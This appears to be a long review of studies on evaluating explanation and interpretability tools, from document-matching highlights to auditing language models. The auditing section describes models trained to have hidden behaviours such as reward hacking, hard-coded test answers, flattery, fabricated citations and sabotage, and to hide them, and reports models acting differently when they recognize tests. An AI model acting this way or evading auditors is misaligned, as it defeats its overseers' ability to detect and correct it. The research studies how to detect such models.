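A meta-reviewer chooses experts to review a paper submitted to a journal or conference. Software first ranks possible reviewers by an affinity score, which measures how closely their past publications match the paper. In an earlier survey of meta-reviewers at language-technology conferences, 20% said these scores were of little or no use.

In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Joon Sik Kim (not the Kim who led *HIVE*), Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting parts of the documents would help people match them. Recruiting meta-reviewers would have been difficult, so the team used a simplified proxy task. Participants read a short summary and had up to three minutes to decide which of three news articles it described. Each article had an affinity score.

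The 271 participants, recruited online, each answered 4 easy and 12 hard questions. The article with the highest score was always correct on easy questions, but on hard ones it was correct only a third of the time, no better than guessing, because all three articles covered a similar topic. The researchers edited summaries where necessary so that a detail in the summary matched only one article.

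One group saw no highlights, and each of the others saw one kind:

- SHAP coloured the words that raised or lowered the affinity score.
- BERTSum, a general summarization method, marked three key sentences in each article.
- Two aids designed for the task found the sentences in each article most similar to each sentence of the summary, and marked any matching phrases within them. One, called Co-occurrence, measured similarity by shared wording, and the other, called Semantic, by meaning.

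| Highlights | Accuracy on hard questions | Time per hard question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 41.7 s |
| SHAP | 35.2% | Less than with none |
| BERTSum | 36.7% | 48.9 s |
| Co-occurrence | Significantly higher than with none | Less than with none |
| Semantic | 58.6% | 32.9 s |

All four differences in accuracy from the control group were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On easy questions, the highlights did not significantly change accuracy, although the Semantic aid again saved time (26.6 seconds compared with 34.4). Most people in every group said the highlights helped, including those who did worse with them.

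### Why the task-specific aids helped

One summary described a volcanic eruption in Chile, and only the correct article mentioned that river levels had risen. Neither SHAP nor BERTSum visibly highlighted this detail, but both task-specific aids did. SHAP explains why the model gave an article its score. On hard questions the scores were close and often favoured the wrong article, so even a perfectly faithful explanation might not have highlighted the detail that identified the correct one.

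SHAP and the task-specific aids also differed in how they were displayed. SHAP could colour words throughout an article, and its users were the most likely to say there were too many highlights. The task-specific aids marked a few sentences and gave each sentence of the summary its own colour. Kim and colleagues note that SHAP's raw output may need further processing. Testing a version that marked only SHAP's top sentences would help show how much of the harm came from the display.

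Other studies also found that directing people to evidence helped. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims that an AI was unsure about. Showing them the AI's evidence and search results without its verdict improved their accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests this is because hints help when they make an answer easier to check, for example by narrowing a long text to a specific hypothesis.

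An assistant designed for one legal task, reviewing requests for default judgments, also made reviewers more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some. The study compared assisted reviewers with unassisted ones, so it does not show whether a general-purpose tool would have helped as much.

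### From news articles to reviewers

The matching task differs from reviewer assignment in ways that favour the task-specific aids. Every question had one correct article, and the researchers had made sure that a detail in the summary identified it, so the task was almost entirely finding matching details. In reviewer assignment, a submitted paper may have many suitable reviewers, and a meta-reviewer has to compare long publication records with a technical paper. The highlights would also have to work on much longer documents, and Kim and colleagues suggest showing them only on request.

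The team did not report how often the task-specific similarity measures alone would have picked the right article. If the measures were usually right, a better matching model might help more than highlights. Later research has largely improved the models. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes newer systems that represent reviewers' expertise in more detail. It still recommends human oversight, especially for interdisciplinary papers, where shared keywords can mislead. Highlights based on shared wording could mislead in the same way.

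Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on the matching study, planned in 2023 to test the aids in more realistic peer-review settings, but no published test with real meta-reviewers seems to have followed. The closest later work studies other tasks. *Co-Matching* (2024) has legal practitioners and a model choose the key sentences in two cases together before the model compares the cases. For *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), researchers interviewed conference meta-reviewers and asked them to rank possible tools, including one that links each argument in a review to the relevant part of the paper. Such rankings can guide design, but they may not identify the tools that improve accuracy, since participants in the matching study liked highlights that made them less accurate.

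The sleep results have similar limits because they come from eight scorers, four recordings, one hospital's annotations and an AI tuned to miss few arousals even if that meant more false alarms. Scorers might accept different suggestions from an AI tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and a clinic that scores differently might see no improvement by its own standard.

### What the missing metrics could have added

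Neither study can show whether the explanation method that did best with people would also have scored best on a metric. The sleep scorers saw attributions from only one method, DeepLIFT, so there was no human ranking of methods. An appendix compares DeepLIFT's attributions with those of another method, GradientSHAP, but the main results include no faithfulness score.

Such a score would have helped explain a puzzling result in the study. Breathing and pulse signals received the highest attributions on average across many suggestions, although official guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. Scorers noticed this, and one asked for more weight on brain waves. The AI may have relied on breathing and pulse, or the random noise used as DeepLIFT's reference input may have distorted the attributions. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of reference could create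 artefacts. Removing the breathing signals and measuring the change in the AI's output would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Kim and colleagues used a computed test only to choose which explanation method to show people. They measured how far each method's attributions differed from random numbers, and chose SHAP because it differed more than Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. This test measures neither faithfulness nor usefulness. The SHAP explanations made people less accurate, but the two rejected methods might have done even worse. Showing participants all three, with the same number of highlights, would have tested whether SHAP was the best choice.

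## Tools for auditing language models

An auditor of a language model tries to find out what drives the model's behaviour, including behaviour its developers never intended, such as flattering every user or avoiding harmful actions only when a prompt looks like a test. With black-box access, the auditor can only send prompts and read the responses. White-box access also lets the auditor read or change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers have built many tools that translate activations into readable descriptions. These tools are useful for auditing if auditors reach the right conclusion more often with them than without them.

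### Sparse autoencoders and their metrics

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Researchers label each feature in words, such as "AI governance and oversight", so an auditor can see which features are active at each token.

For an activation x, the autoencoder produces:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

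Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, fⱼ is its strength (zero for most features), and b is a constant. The reconstruction error is ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Researchers also put the rebuilt activation into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

A sparse autoencoder with low reconstruction error preserves most of the model's activation, but its features may not match the concepts the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

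In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says that his team at Google DeepMind worked on algorithmic metrics for autoencoders in the first half of 2024 but learned little about whether autoencoders were useful. The team then tried them on tasks with objective scores. For one task, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, and the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

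Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple alternatives also matched autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality datasets. They warn in a post about this research, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

Nanda concludes that autoencoders did badly when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but well when they needed ideas about why a model behaved unexpectedly. Audits often start with a need for such ideas, so autoencoders should be more useful for auditing than for detecting harmful prompts.

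### Four human teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested auditing with people. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used during training, known as reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

People can therefore succeed at such an audit, but four results are too few to show which tools helped. If a tool raised a team's chance of success from 50% to 75%, researchers would need about 60 teams with the tool and 60 without it to detect the increase reliably, according to the power formula used for the fraud trials. A team also can't audit the same model again once it knows the answer.

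*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using an AI agent as the investigator. The agent keeps no memory of earlier audits, so the researchers could run more than 11,000.

### Success rates in AuditBench

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with openly available weights. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as making up citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained each behaviour into some models with example conversations and into others with fictional documents describing it.

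Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained all the models not to confess. The weaker form of this training showed the models only good answers, and the stronger form also penalized confessions.

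The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and 12 of the 13 configurations added one tool. At the end of each audit, it listed ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table shows the paper's success rates across all 56 models.

| Addition to ordinary chat | What it does | Successful audits |
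|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Has the model write the user's message in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Fixes the first words of the model's answer to many prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, unscaffolded | Leaves the agent to write each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
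| Petri | Summarizes 50 conversations that another auditing agent had with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the activations towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only black-box access. In each, a second language model writes a batch of 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent gets all the responses at once. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the underlying techniques are valuable but that agents need help using them. However, they didn't test a scaffolded version of ordinary chat. Some of the gain may come from reading many more responses, which don't count towards the agent's 25,000-token limit.

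The five white-box tools helped mainly where audits were already fairly easy. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the weaker training, the average changed by less than a percentage point. On the two groups with the stronger training, the average fell by 3.5 and 3.8 points. Autoencoders gave little benefit in any group, although they helped with particular behaviours. In one group, agents found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits with an autoencoder and 1 of 16 without one.

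Averages over 14 behaviours also depend on which behaviours the researchers chose. Agents with Petri did slightly worse overall than agents with chat alone. But in 41 of 64 audits, agents with Petri noticed that a model deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. Agents noticed a model's concern with animal welfare in 37 audits with Petri and 60 with chat alone. A benchmark with more behaviours of the kind that agents find with Petri could have reversed the ranking.

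The scoring rule is also lenient, because it doesn't penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses in a list of ten. A developer with the same list would have to investigate all ten.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They ran each tool on fixed prompts and asked a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the complete audit, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

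Some of the gap arose because agents did not use the tools. In two-thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. In models trained on documents, agents with the ordinary version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. These failures are weak evidence about how useful text completion itself is.

Other tools distracted agents from better strategies. Honesty steering often led models to describe faults they did not have, and agents followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. In half of the audits with summaries, agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

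Agents also misread good evidence. One model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but agents mistook it for flattery. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder highlighted a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hard-coded answers.

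The modular test could not detect this last problem because its judge was given the answer. Recognizing that a programming feature fits a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from that feature and many irrelevant ones. The researchers used a similar test to choose settings for several tools, so they may have tuned those tools to produce evidence that only a reader who already knew the behaviour would notice.

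A second modular test comes closer to an audit. A language model reads all of a tool's output and makes ten guesses without knowing the answer, but it cannot query the target model. Comparing the two tests with a full audit helps show whether a failure occurred because the evidence was missing, too obscure to interpret, or clear but badly followed up.

### Editing prompts to find causes

When researchers implant a behaviour in a model, they know what an auditing tool should find, but the behaviour may be unusually easy to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead tested tools on behaviour that nobody had implanted. Their system, CHIVE, finds odd responses to prompts taken mostly from real conversations, then edits the prompts to investigate those responses.

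In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing this function, where random() gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min

With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained the same kind of mistake. When an AI investigator renamed max and min to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same, so the misleading names had caused the error.

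Each experiment provides a test question with a measured answer. Another agent, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers count a claim as true only if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false only if the change was at most 15 points.

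The researchers tested three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and natural-language autoencoders (which describe an activation in words). The table shows the results for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the share of pairs in which the predictor gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

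| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | **0.819** | **0.793** | **0.814** |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors. Changing the number of tool calls or the amount of output for Opus 4.8 moved the score by between −0.012 and +0.004 from its transcript-only level. The researchers also had another AI model work overnight on better prompts and settings, without success. Repeating the test with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result.

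### Why the transcript was enough

To explain this result, Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions. For 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, only three sets of descriptions stated that the edited feature caused it. The descriptions usually mentioned the feature and the behaviour separately, and the transcript given to the predictor already contained both.

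Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised the score by only 0.001.

Some clues were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked about goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma chose the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32 that changing the default would matter. In fact, changing it removed the behaviour.

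CHIVE differs from tests with implanted behaviours partly in what the activations contain. Fine-tuning can make a model represent a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In one earlier experiment, for example, a model kept a secret word, and an investigator could find it by looking for active concepts that nobody had mentioned. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, but it is hard to work out which of the many details there matters.

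The same data can also be used to test whether a model has special knowledge of itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two language models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But in a comparison of two small models, each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own after the same training. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning how a model usually behaves, not from access to its internal state.

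### Another proxy task

Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without a tool, by editing the prompt and seeing what happens. Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running that experiment. In their post for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they call the evaluation a proxy. Anthropic mainly uses such tools in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, for questions that no simple experiment can settle.

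A system card may claim that a model knew it was concealing something, while CHIVE's questions are about whether an edit would change what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues argue that claims about knowledge often imply a prediction about behaviour. For example, if readers are told that a model saw a way around its permissions as legitimate, they will assume that it would have behaved differently if it hadn't. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until the tools do better on predictions that researchers can check.

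In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, apparently by co-author Samuel Marks, the commenter says the test is fair but not the strongest case for reading activations. The commenter expects reading activations to help more when behaviour alone can't answer the question. For instance, an auditor may want to know whether a model refrained from serious harm only because it recognized a test. Editing the prompt won't help if nobody can write a test that looks real and gives the model a chance to cause such harm.

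This is a good reason not to dismiss the tools, but it is not evidence that they work in those harder cases. Most system cards do not compare the tools with someone who has read only the transcript. The study of anaesthetists lacked a similar comparison. Adding a transcript-only reader to each case study would take little effort and would at least show which conclusions depended on the tool.

### Models that explain themselves badly

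In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled how well models explain themselves to test when access to their internals helps with auditing. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. One model, for example, answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Its input also lists seven irrelevant details.

One set of models learned to give the true reasons for each answer, another to give convincing reasons based on the wrong details, and a third got no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten inputs with a model's answers, sometimes with one kind of additional information. It then had to predict the model's answers to new inputs.

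| Added to the ten examples | No explanation training | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | **81.8%** | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | **79.7%** | 79.4% | **78.7%** |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when the reasons it gave were true. Otherwise, the agent did best with gradient-based attribution, which applies the idea of a saliency map to details of the input. Relevance patching refines this idea. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which is meant to follow the computation through the network, did not reliably help.

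Zhong and colleagues warn that a white-box tool can appear useful only because the comparison did not include a good enough attempt to question the model. They prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Y is the model's answer to a new input X, D is the set of examples already seen, V is the model's explanation, and W is the tool's output. I is the amount of information W adds about Y once the investigator has D, V and X. If I is 0.005 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), an ideal investigator could gain at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points, from W.

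A tool can also help by making up for an investigator's poor reasoning. A simple program, given only the ten examples and the fact that the rule was a decision tree, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings. It did better than the language-model agent with the same examples, and almost matched relevance patching when the reasons were false. Some of the tool's apparent benefit may therefore come from helping the agent find patterns already in the examples.

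Pando also shows that a modular score can overstate a tool's effect on the final task. In the models without explanation training, relevance patching raised the F1 score for identifying the relevant details by 16.8 points, but raised prediction accuracy by only 4.7 points. The two gains can differ because an agent may know that risk matters without knowing whether the threshold is 50 or 70.

An analysis of the tools' outputs suggests why they differed. Whether a detail belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but almost none of the variation in the scores of most autoencoder-based tools. The output of the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into words, depended mainly on which detail it was reading, whether or not the rule used that detail.

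AuditBench and CHIVE included autoencoders and activation oracles but not gradient-based attribution, the kind of tool that did best in Pando, so their results don't rule out a benefit from it. However, Pando's task suits attribution unusually well because every rule depends on one to four of ten labelled details. Real conversations don't have labelled details, and a hidden loyalty may not depend on any single word of the prompt.

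### AI agents in place of human auditors

When these studies are meant to apply to people, the AI investigator is a simulated user. Like the trained agents that attempted the furniture task, it may use a tool differently from a person. A human expert might try text completion more than once, or recognize that a confession under honesty steering is false. Haiku's failure to use a tool is therefore only weak evidence that a human team would fail too.

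AI investigators also differ in how they respond to the same tool. In CHIVE, the natural-language autoencoder lowered the score of Opus 4.8 by 0.006 and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.139. A researcher would have judged the tool harmful after testing only Gemini, but merely useless after testing only Opus. Since two language models can differ this much, researchers can hardly use one as a stand-in for human auditors without comparing it with them directly.

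In some audits, however, the user of the tool is an AI agent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic uses agents to help audit its new models because human audits take time and are hard to validate. One of its agents found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. For these audits, a benchmark with an AI investigator tests the tool with the kind of user it will actually have, if the agent in the benchmark resembles the one in the audit.

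Many real audits fall between these two cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent. Together they identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their aims, so they were easier to catch than models that do. Repeating the audit with the person alone and with the agent alone would show what each contributed.

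Researchers could test whether agents can choose tools for people by having agents and people audit the same models, with and without two or three tools. They would need far more than four human teams, but each team could audit several models with different hidden behaviours, as long as it had not seen them before.

### Present tasks and basic understanding

Some researchers object that it is too early to judge basic science by tests like these. A tool may fail because the current version is poor, because the investigator uses it badly, or because it can add little on that task. Karvonen and colleagues accept that activations may contain the causal information their tools missed, and suggest that developers could train better tools on CHIVE's data.

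*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly calls continued work on more ambitious sparse autoencoders reasonable for researchers with a promising idea, but distinguishes this from believing that current autoencoders are already good. A tool's failure on a task is stronger evidence against using the tool now than against continuing the line of research behind it.

Nanda also accepts curiosity-driven research but wants it tested objectively fairly soon. His team aims to explore a question for about two weeks and then look for a task that would show whether the findings are true and useful. Two weeks may be too short for work whose benefits take years to appear, but researchers can also spend years reducing reconstruction error without learning whether the features are real.

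The strongest case for interpretability in Nanda's talk came from a very simple method. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model was good at recognizing tests. Researchers computed the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations while it ran. This seemed to stop the model from treating the tests as tests, so they could measure its behaviour again. Nanda notes that attempts to reverse-engineer the whole model contributed nothing to this result.

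His claim that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations also needs testing against a simple alternative. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced the wording. A stronger test would collect unexplained behaviours and have investigators write down their guesses before seeing any tool's output.

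## Whether a ranking carries over to other users and tasks

In the auditing studies, the same tool barely affected one AI investigator and badly misled another. A team that picks an explanation method because it ranked first in a published comparison assumes that it would also rank first for the team's own users and tasks. This assumption, called ranking transfer, combines three claims that need separate evidence: that a metric's ranking of methods predicts how they will rank with people, that a ranking found with one group of users holds for a different group, and that a ranking found on one task holds for a different task.

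The cases so far test these claims very unevenly.

| Comparison | Claim it tests | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Shapley formulas | Metric to people | 8 | Metrics were no guide to clarity, and no reliable accuracy ranking emerged |
| Heat maps for predicting a classifier | Metric to people, task to task | 6 | Deletion scores were no guide, and the order changed between tasks |
| Masked faces | Metric to people | 3 | Stable order with people, unstable order with the classifier |
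| LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Metric to people | 3 | Different winners |
| Checking labels on photographs | Users to users | 2 | Same order with researchers and with lay people on ImageNet |
| Heat maps and prototypes for birds | Task to task | 4 | Grad-CAM went from last to first |
| Furniture prices and data errors | Task to task | 3 | Order reversed |
| Two fraud trials | Task to task | 3 | No reliable order in either trial |

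Only one comparison involved two groups of users, and it covered just two kinds of explanation, similar photographs and Grad-CAM. The lay people's ranking also changed between ImageNet and the dog photographs. The sleep and document-matching studies do not test whether a ranking carries over.

### Counting the pairs that agree

Kendall's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of methods and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

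τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs of methods that are in the same order in both rankings, D is the number that are in opposite orders, and n is the number of methods. The denominator is the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0 on average.

For the human results on the furniture and data-error tasks, the calculation has three pairs.

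| Pair | Better on furniture prices | Better on data errors |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and GAM | LIME | GAM |
| LIME and SHAP | LIME | SHAP |
| GAM and SHAP | GAM | SHAP |

All three pairs change order, so τ = (0 − 3)/3 = −1. But two random rankings of three methods would be exact reverses of each other one time in six.

The accuracy figures are better evidence than the correlation. Chen, Johnson and colleagues found that LIME's lead on the furniture task and its last place on the data-error task were both statistically significant, but that GAM and SHAP did not differ significantly on either task. So LIME's move from best to worst is well supported, but the order of the other two could be due to chance. The display also changed with the task, which may have contributed to the reversal.

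A rank correlation can't show much with so few methods. The last column below gives the smallest correlation, positive or negative, that would be significant at the 5% level if no methods were tied.

| Methods | Chance of identical rankings | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | None |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | None |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 1 in 40,320 | 0.64 |
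| 10 | 1 in 3.6 million | 0.51 |

Even perfect agreement between four methods falls short, because a test that also counts perfect reversals puts the probability at one in 12.

Colin and colleagues tested six heat-map methods on three tasks, which comes closer to a real test of whether a ranking carries over. The methods' Utility scores had a correlation of −0.13 between the husky and leaf tasks, 0.33 between the leaf and fox tasks, and −0.80 between the husky and fox tasks. In a single comparison, a value as extreme as −0.80 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but this was one of three comparisons, and no method helped people on the fox task. The results show no sign of a stable ranking, but they don't establish a reversal either.

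### How noise hides agreement

Two rankings can disagree because the methods really do rank differently or because the scores are noisy. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between methods, and it equals the correlation one would expect if researchers repeated the study. For an ordinary correlation between two sets of scores, the effect of noise is:

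observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the two reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between a metric and people's accuracy is 0.7, and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the metric and 0.4 for the user study. The expected observed correlation is then 0.7 × √0.32, or about 0.40. Noise also shrinks Kendall's correlation, which uses a different scale. If the scores follow a normal distribution, its true value in this example would be about 0.49 and its observed value about 0.26, which is far from statistically significant with ten methods.

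The reliability of a user study depends on how much the methods differ and how many decisions people make:

R = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the methods' true accuracies and s is the standard error of each measured accuracy. The next table assumes that people are right about 80% of the time, that σ is 3 percentage points and that decisions are independent.

| Decisions per method | Standard error | Reliability |
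|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.36 |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 0.74 |
| 1,500 | 1.0 point | 0.89 |

Real studies do somewhat worse, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. If the methods barely differ, reliability can be low even with a large sample, as may have happened with accuracy in the Feedzai study.

Noise pulls correlations towards zero, which weakens the evidence that metrics fail to predict accuracy. But noise rarely produces significant differences in opposite directions, so it does not explain LIME's change in rank.

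### Predicting the AI or making the decision

Many user studies replace the real decision with a proxy task, such as predicting what the model will do. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and simulated an AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four meals the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

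In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and the rest saw only the AI's answer or had no AI help.

| | Proxy task, similar meals | Proxy task, ingredients | Real decision, similar meals | Real decision, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
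| Trust (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

The rankings by trust and preference reversed. This probably wasn't due to chance, because the differences were statistically significant in both experiments and the team got the same main results when it repeated them.

For accuracy, by contrast, the proxy task showed no difference between the explanations. A researcher relying on it would have missed the advantage of similar meals when the AI was wrong, but would not have been led to the wrong method. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in the real decision either. When the AI was right, people shown ingredients were right slightly more often than people shown similar meals (81% compared with 78%), but this gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, ingredient lists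 would lead to higher overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, whereas people making their own decision can skip it. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding. Those making real decisions may have avoided the effort by accepting the AI's answer.

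A third study by the same team fits this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the real decision in person while describing their thoughts aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Having to talk about each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, the way researchers observe participants can change a ranking. However, these participants may also have had different preferences from the online workers in the other experiments.

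Ratings were also a poor substitute for performance within the real decision, since people trusted the ingredient lists more but caught more errors with the similar meals. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, 189 people learned to choose the best age to start claiming a Social Security pension. Those who received informative explanations later made smaller errors than those who received placebos, but the two groups were equally satisfied. Informative explanations had also beaten placebos in the team's chess study. That result held across two very different tasks, perhaps because the placebos had no useful content for either.

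Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, found biases in how people rated heat maps from Grad-CAM and LIME. The ratings depended partly on the kind of error in a map and on how the researchers displayed the map. They propose comparing maps with regions that ten people marked as important, which is easier to repeat than collecting new ratings. This comparison still measures plausibility, and they say it does not test whether a map is faithful to the model.

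### Experts and novices

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined why studies of AI assistance contradict each other. By their count, only 12 of 41 papers tested a system with the experts it was meant for, although the survey's numbers vary slightly between sections.

Automation bias is one example. Nine studies found it, and the four that did not all had experts doing tasks from their own work. Most of the nine used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or gave experts unfamiliar tasks. The few that found it among experts doing familiar work found weaker evidence.

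This pattern suggests that results from crowd workers may not apply to experts, but the studies also differed in their incentives and tasks, so the survey cannot show which of these differences mattered. In most of the studies that found automation bias, participants had to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present case. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend repeating studies with different user groups and reporting participants' expertise in the subject, in data analysis and in AI.

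Experts probably need different explanations from other users. According to the survey, experts can often judge a case from the raw data, so they care less about why a model made one prediction and more about how it works in general. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who consider a ranked list of influential variables a clear explanation, while decision-makers want to know how a feasible change would affect the prediction. A SHAP list could satisfy the engineers without answering the decision-makers' question. But differences in what people want are not evidence that methods would rank differently by performance.

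In one study, the benefit of heat maps carried over from one group of users to another. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested them with factory workers checking electronic products and with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI's score, and about half also saw a heat map. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on normal and abnormal cases.

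| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
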